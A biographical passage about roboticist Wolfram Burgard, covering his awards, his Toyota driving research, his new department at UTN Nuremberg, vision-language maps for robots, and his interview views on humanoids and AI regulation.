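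Stachniss (2006) remained in Burgard's group for years. In 2013 the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave Stachniss its Early Career Award for work on robots that navigate and build maps without prior knowledge of their surroundings (University of Freiburg, *Freiburger Informatiker erhält Nachwuchspreis*, 2013). By November 2015 he was a professor at Bonn, and he served as second examiner for Sprunk's Freiburg thesis, *Highly Accurate Mobile Robot Navigation* (2015).

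### The Leibniz Prize

The DFG gave Burgard the Leibniz Prize in 2009, one of eleven winners chosen from 141 candidates. The prize came with 2.5 million euros for research. The European grant a year later brought this to five million euros, and he told the university that the second award had "almost seemed to be a bit too much".

The foundation honoured him mainly for his work on global localization and spoke of a "paradigm change". That is a fair description. In the early 1990s, robots usually tracked a single best guess of their position, and ten years later many kept a whole range of possibilities. But Burgard did not bring this about alone. Three other teams had published versions of Markov localization by 1996, and he was one of four people who developed the faster particle filter.

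Burgard's strongest claim to credit is for the fine grid of 1996, which made the method precise enough for a crowded museum, though Fox had a large part in it too. AAAI gave that paper an honourable mention for its Classic Paper Award in 2014. Burgard was the only one of the four to win the Leibniz Prize because it is for researchers who work in Germany, and by 2009 Dellaert, Fox and Thrun were all at American universities.

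### Academies, fellowships and presidency

Burgard joined the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities in 2012 and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, in 2014. He became a fellow of the European AI association in 2008, of AAAI in 2009 and of the IEEE in 2015. He is also a fellow of ELLIS, a European network for machine learning.

Some of these honours also recognised his Freiburg work. The IEEE made him a fellow for "contributions to mobile robot navigation and simultaneous localization and mapping" (SLAM), according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Wolfram Burgard elevated to IEEE Fellow*. In 2018 he received the Harashima Award of IROS, a major robotics conference, for pioneering research on SLAM. In 2020 ICRA, another large conference, gave its Milestone Award to the first paper on Monte Carlo localization, published 21 years earlier.

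The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, which then had more than 10,000 members, elected Burgard president. The University of Freiburg's *Wolfram Burgard heads leading robotics club* (2017), published before he took office, gave his term as 2019 and 2020. His CV gives it as March 2018 to December 2019, which is more plausible because he lists himself as past president from January 2020.

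## What did he do at Toyota, and what is he doing in Nuremberg?

At the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the carmaker's research company in California, Burgard worked on automated driving and on ways to train cars with data from Toyota's fleet. Since 2022 he has been building up a computer science department at UTN. His group there uses foundation models to help robots recognize objects and follow instructions. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

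### Guardian and Chauffeur

Burgard was on leave from his Freiburg professorship while he was a vice president at TRI from 2019 to 2021, according to a speaker's profile from the FinTech Awards.

Toyota was developing two systems at the time. Chauffeur was meant to drive the car alone, eventually with nobody supervising it, while Guardian left a person at the wheel and helped when the driving became too difficult. Gill Pratt wrote for Toyota in December 2019 that Chauffeur faced two obstacles: a machine has to learn the unwritten give-and-take between human drivers, and the public has to accept that driverless cars will still crash now and then. Toyota therefore developed both systems from the same technology. Guardian could also run in a self-driving car as a second check on the driving.

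Burgard (2020), in *(Self-)Supervised Learning for Perception Tasks in Automated Driving*, described a plan to put Guardian into more and more ordinary cars and so turn the entire Toyota fleet into "a giant data collection system". Starting with driver assistance made sense because such a system can go on sale and record real traffic long before a car can drive itself.

Recordings from millions of cars are of little use if people first have to mark every pedestrian and traffic light in them by hand, so TRI concentrated on self-supervised learning, in which a program learns from the recordings without labels. For example, it can estimate how far away everything in one video frame is, use those distances to predict the next frame, and compare the prediction with the frame the camera took. It then uses the error to improve its estimates. In a seminar abstract from the same years, *Probabilistic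 Robotics and Autonomous Driving*, Burgard wrote that TRI was planning to use its "data advantage" in this way to speed up the development of self-driving cars.

He kept using his older methods. Toyota Research Institute's *Dr. Wolfram Burgard Presents to the Ken Kennedy Institute at Rice University* (2020) summarizes a talk in which he started from probabilistic robotics and presented machine learning as an extension of it. He argued that no sensor or motor is perfect, so a car, like any robot, has to deal with uncertainty. Five years later he still opened talks with almost the same sentence, as in *The Challenges to Realize Embodied AI/Physical AI* (2025).

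Burgard's CV lists ten patents, at least five of them about road vehicles. Their subjects include crossing an intersection, deciding what to do when input signals conflict, and learning to drive by imitation. Another patent combines automatic labelling of traffic lights with federated learning, in which each car trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the shared model. These subjects fit his work at TRI, but the CV gives only the patents' titles, so it is unclear which belong to Toyota.

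After leaving TRI, he returned to Freiburg. He gave the talk *Probabilistic and Deep Learning Approaches for Robot Navigation and Autonomous Driving* as a member of the university in October 2021, which supports the later of the two end dates for his professorship there.

### A new department

The University of Technology Nuremberg (UTN), founded in 2021, is Bavaria's first new public university since 1978. As founding chair, Burgard has to build a department from scratch, with AI and robotics as the first focus of its teaching and research. The university quotes him as welcoming its mix of technical subjects and the humanities, and the chance to help shape it.

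The department has changed its name. In 2022, the caption to a press photo in idw's *Prof. Dr. Wolfram Burgard erhält IEEE Robotics and Automation Technical Field Award 2022* called it the "Department Engineering". TUM MIRMI's *Probabilistic and Deep Learning Techniques for Robot Navigation and Automated Driving* (2023), which announces a lecture in Munich that December, still calls it the Engineering Department. By May 2025 it was the Department of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence.

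Bavaria pays for his chair through a programme for top professors, which gives each of them up to five million euros for a five-year term. A term that began in 2022 will end in 2027. The money is for making robot navigation more robust, especially in places where things move and change.

UTN is still far from its planned size of about 6,000 students and 200 professors. When the University of Technology Nuremberg (2025) announced Burgard's latest award, the city's mayor described the university as "in the start-up phase". In August 2026 his group had eight doctoral researchers, a postdoctoral researcher and a guest researcher. It works alongside a junior group, led by Tanja Kaiser, that works on teams of cooperating robots. Burgard was still founding chair in July 2026, according to the University of Technology Nuremberg's *Prof. Wolfram Burgard*.

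Two of his recent projects involve foundation models or generative AI. AI.BAY, a Bavarian initiative to develop foundation models, runs from 2025 to 2028 with funding from the state's science ministry. GeniusRobot, which the federal research ministry has funded since 2024, applies generative models to grasping and handling objects and aims for models that people can interpret.

### Maps that a robot can search with words

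A map from a program such as GMapping shows where a robot can drive, but not which obstacle is the sofa. In *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation*, Huang, Mees and colleagues (2025) add that information with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and their captions. The model turns a picture or a word into a list of numbers, and the lists for a picture of a sofa and the word "sofa" are similar. Chenguang Huang worked on this with Burgard at UTN, while Oier Mees, a former doctoral student of Burgard's, was at Berkeley and Andy Zeng was at Google.

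The program builds and searches the map as follows:

1. The robot travels through the rooms with a camera that records colour and distance. A SLAM system estimates where the camera was for each picture.
2. The vision-language model produces a list of numbers for every pixel.
3. From the pixel's distance and the camera's position, the program calculates which cell of a floor grid the pixel belongs to.
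4. It averages all the lists that fall into a cell, including those from different pictures of the same object.
5. When a user names some categories, such as "sofa", "table" and "other", the program turns each word into a list too. It compares the lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Each cell gets the word with the highest total.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, with "sofa" as (1, 0) and "table" as (0, 1). The camera records a cell three times and gets (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, 0.1) and, with a table partly in the way, (0.4, 0.6). The average is (0.7, 0.3). "Sofa" scores 0.7 and "table" 0.3, so the cell counts as sofa despite the one bad view.

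Because nobody has to decide the categories in advance, different robots can use the same map. A robot on wheels will go round a table if its list of obstacles includes "table", while a drone whose list leaves the word out can fly over it. In simulated rooms, this made the drone's routes only slightly more efficient.

A request such as "between the sofa and the TV" refers to empty floor, which has no label to search for. To handle such a request, a large language model writes a few lines of code that look up both objects and send the robot to the point halfway between them. The researchers first show the model examples of commands with the matching code.

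Huang and colleagues tested the maps in a simulator on 21 routes with four goals each. The robot had to stop within a metre of each goal. The table shows how often it reached one, two, three or all four in a row.

| Method | 1 goal | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Nav (a network of stored pictures) | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| CoW (searches for one named object at a time) | 33% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
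| Same kind of map, less precise features | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues' map | 62% | 33% | 14% | 10% |
| Map with perfect labels | 76% | 48% | 33% | 29% |

The new map was the best of the practical methods, but with it the robot completed only two of the 21 routes, or 10 percent. Even with perfect labels it completed only six, so better object recognition would solve only part of the problem. The language model, which OpenAI released in 2022, may have been another weak point.

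The same article adds sounds and pictures, so that a user can ask for "the table near the sound of breaking glass". The program gives every place a score between 0 and 1 for each part of the request and multiplies the scores. Suppose there are two tables, and the robot once heard glass break one metre from the first and four metres from the second. The score for the sound falls by 0.01 every five centimetres, so the first table gets 0.8 and the second 0.2. Both score 1 for being tables, so the robot goes to the first. Markov localization multiplies evidence in much the same way and similarly assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

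The extra clue made the program much more accurate. When the same sound occurred in several places, the program located the right one to within half a metre in 26 percent of cases using the sound alone, and in 54 percent when the request also named a nearby object. When it had to pick the right one of several similar objects, a picture taken nearby raised its success rate from 8 to 62 percent.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the maps will improve as foundation models do. Their results support this only for sound, where a newer model raised the success rate from 71 to 81 percent. They also tested two newer vision methods, but one made almost no difference and the other made the robot worse at finding objects.

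A real mobile robot completed 10 of 20 tasks in a room with several similar chairs, boxes and backpacks, and 6 of 10 harder tasks that combined objects, sounds, pictures and positions. A robot arm at a table did much better, coming within ten centimetres of all 32 goals defined by a picture or sound and 9 of 13 named objects. In both tests the researchers added the sounds to the recordings afterwards. They had tried loudspeakers with the mobile robot, but its own vibration drowned them out.

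The program records the robot's position when it picks up a sound, which may be some way from the source. People who walk past during mapping leave false traces, and the map goes out of date when someone moves the furniture. In 2025, Huang, Burgard and a colleague published a method for tracking moved objects, but it is not yet part of these maps. The mobile robot also still needed a laser-based program to determine its position while mapping. This work adds information to maps, although Burgard had hoped in 2017 for robots that need none.

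His group has also taught a robot vacuum cleaner to steer round cables but pick up crumbs. Reihaneh Mirjalili, who finished her doctorate with him in 2025, did this by combining large vision-language models with small programs that can learn, Metropolregion Nürnberg reports.

### Awards since 2022

The IEEE gave Burgard its Robotics and Automation Technical Field Award in 2022. UTN's background sheet dates the award to 2021, perhaps using the year of the announcement, but his CV and the university's 2025 press release give 2022. Also in 2022, he shared a best-paper award for CALVIN, a test of whether robots can carry out long series of tasks from instructions in ordinary language.

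The Open X-Embodiment paper, which combines training data from many kinds of robot, won the best-paper award at ICRA in 2024. Burgard was one of so many authors that the award doesn't show how much he contributed.

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave him its Pioneer Award in Atlanta on 22 May 2025 for his work on "probabilistic state estimation, perception, and learning in robotics". State estimation includes localization, so the award covers his work from Bonn onwards.

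### Robots as colleagues and housemates

Burgard told Lorenz Steinke (2022), in *A world of work with mixed robo-human teams*, that robots could soon relieve people of long walks in warehouses, but that complex assembly together with humans was still a long way off. He thought it highly unlikely that people would run out of work, because progress depends on human intuition and creativity, which he saw no way to reproduce in a robot even in the very distant future. He also doubted that robots need consciousness.

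Two years later, the new humanoid robots at the World Robot Conference in Beijing impressed him. A few years earlier, such machines had hung from ropes while a student stood by. His main reservation, in *Interview with Roboticist Wolfram Burgard* (Tian, 2024), was that they have cameras and lasers but lack a proper sense of touch and force. He expected "real humanoid robots" within five to ten years, but said a robust perception system could take more than a decade and that homes would be harder than factories. He also found Europeans too pessimistic about new technology and wanted them to respond faster, as China and the United States do.

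Language models had changed his view of what information is available to a robot without special training. For example, if a model is asked how to pick up a doll, its output will include advice not to grab it by the head. In the same interview he said that even the best foundation models fail, so a robot must keep measuring its own uncertainty. He sees combining such models with probabilistic methods in one system as the main difficulty.

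In August 2026 he spoke in Beijing again, this time about robots in the home. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) published the talk in Chinese. Burgard argued that text and pictures from the internet are not enough to train a household robot. It also needs data from the physical world, above all from touch, so that it can predict how an object will feel and how hard to grip it. Even to open a drawer, it must know what a drawer is, where to pull and when the drawer counts as open. A robot that packs shopping should know not to put an apple under a can.

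To get enough data, he proposed an internet of robots. Robots all over the world would send in their data, one model would learn from all of it, and every robot would benefit. This is close to Toyota's plan for its cars. He pointed out that retraining a large model every few months is already difficult, whereas robots that learn from their daily work might need a new version overnight. He said successful home robots would take several more years.

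### Risks and regulation

Burgard has said little about how governments should regulate AI. He belonged to the Responsible AI research group at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies, according to the Science Media Center Germany. *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which he edited with a lawyer, a neurologist and a philosopher, dates the group to 2018–2021. In the introduction, Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, including Burgard, warn of biased systems, damage to political debate and autonomous weapons, and write that there is an "urgent need for responsible governance". Other contributors wrote the chapters on law and policy.

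His own chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly an introduction to the technology, but he also explains why it is hard to prove that a self-driving car is safe. The structures that a learning system develops are difficult to interpret, so engineers generally cannot show safety by analysis and have to rely on extensive field tests. On the last page he writes that there is a high demand for behaviour that people can understand where a robot's mistake could badly hurt someone.

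He was more relaxed about this in the 2024 interview. If a robot performs better than a human, he said, it might not need to explain itself, and people's explanations of their own actions are often wrong too. He admitted that a model's account of a robot's behaviour could be just a story. He also suggested that language models might judge whether an action would harm a person with at least 90 percent accuracy. That would be progress, but at 90 percent, a robot that faced ten such decisions a day would get one wrong on average. He told Steinke firmly that people would not want to hand over the administration of justice to AI.

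The risk most relevant to Burgard's own plans is in fleet learning, where many robots learn together from their users. In the 2022 chapter, he asks how to guarantee that nobody teaches them dangerous behaviour, and calls this an open research problem. He did not discuss the problem in Beijing in 2026, although an internet of robots could spread such behaviour to every connected machine.
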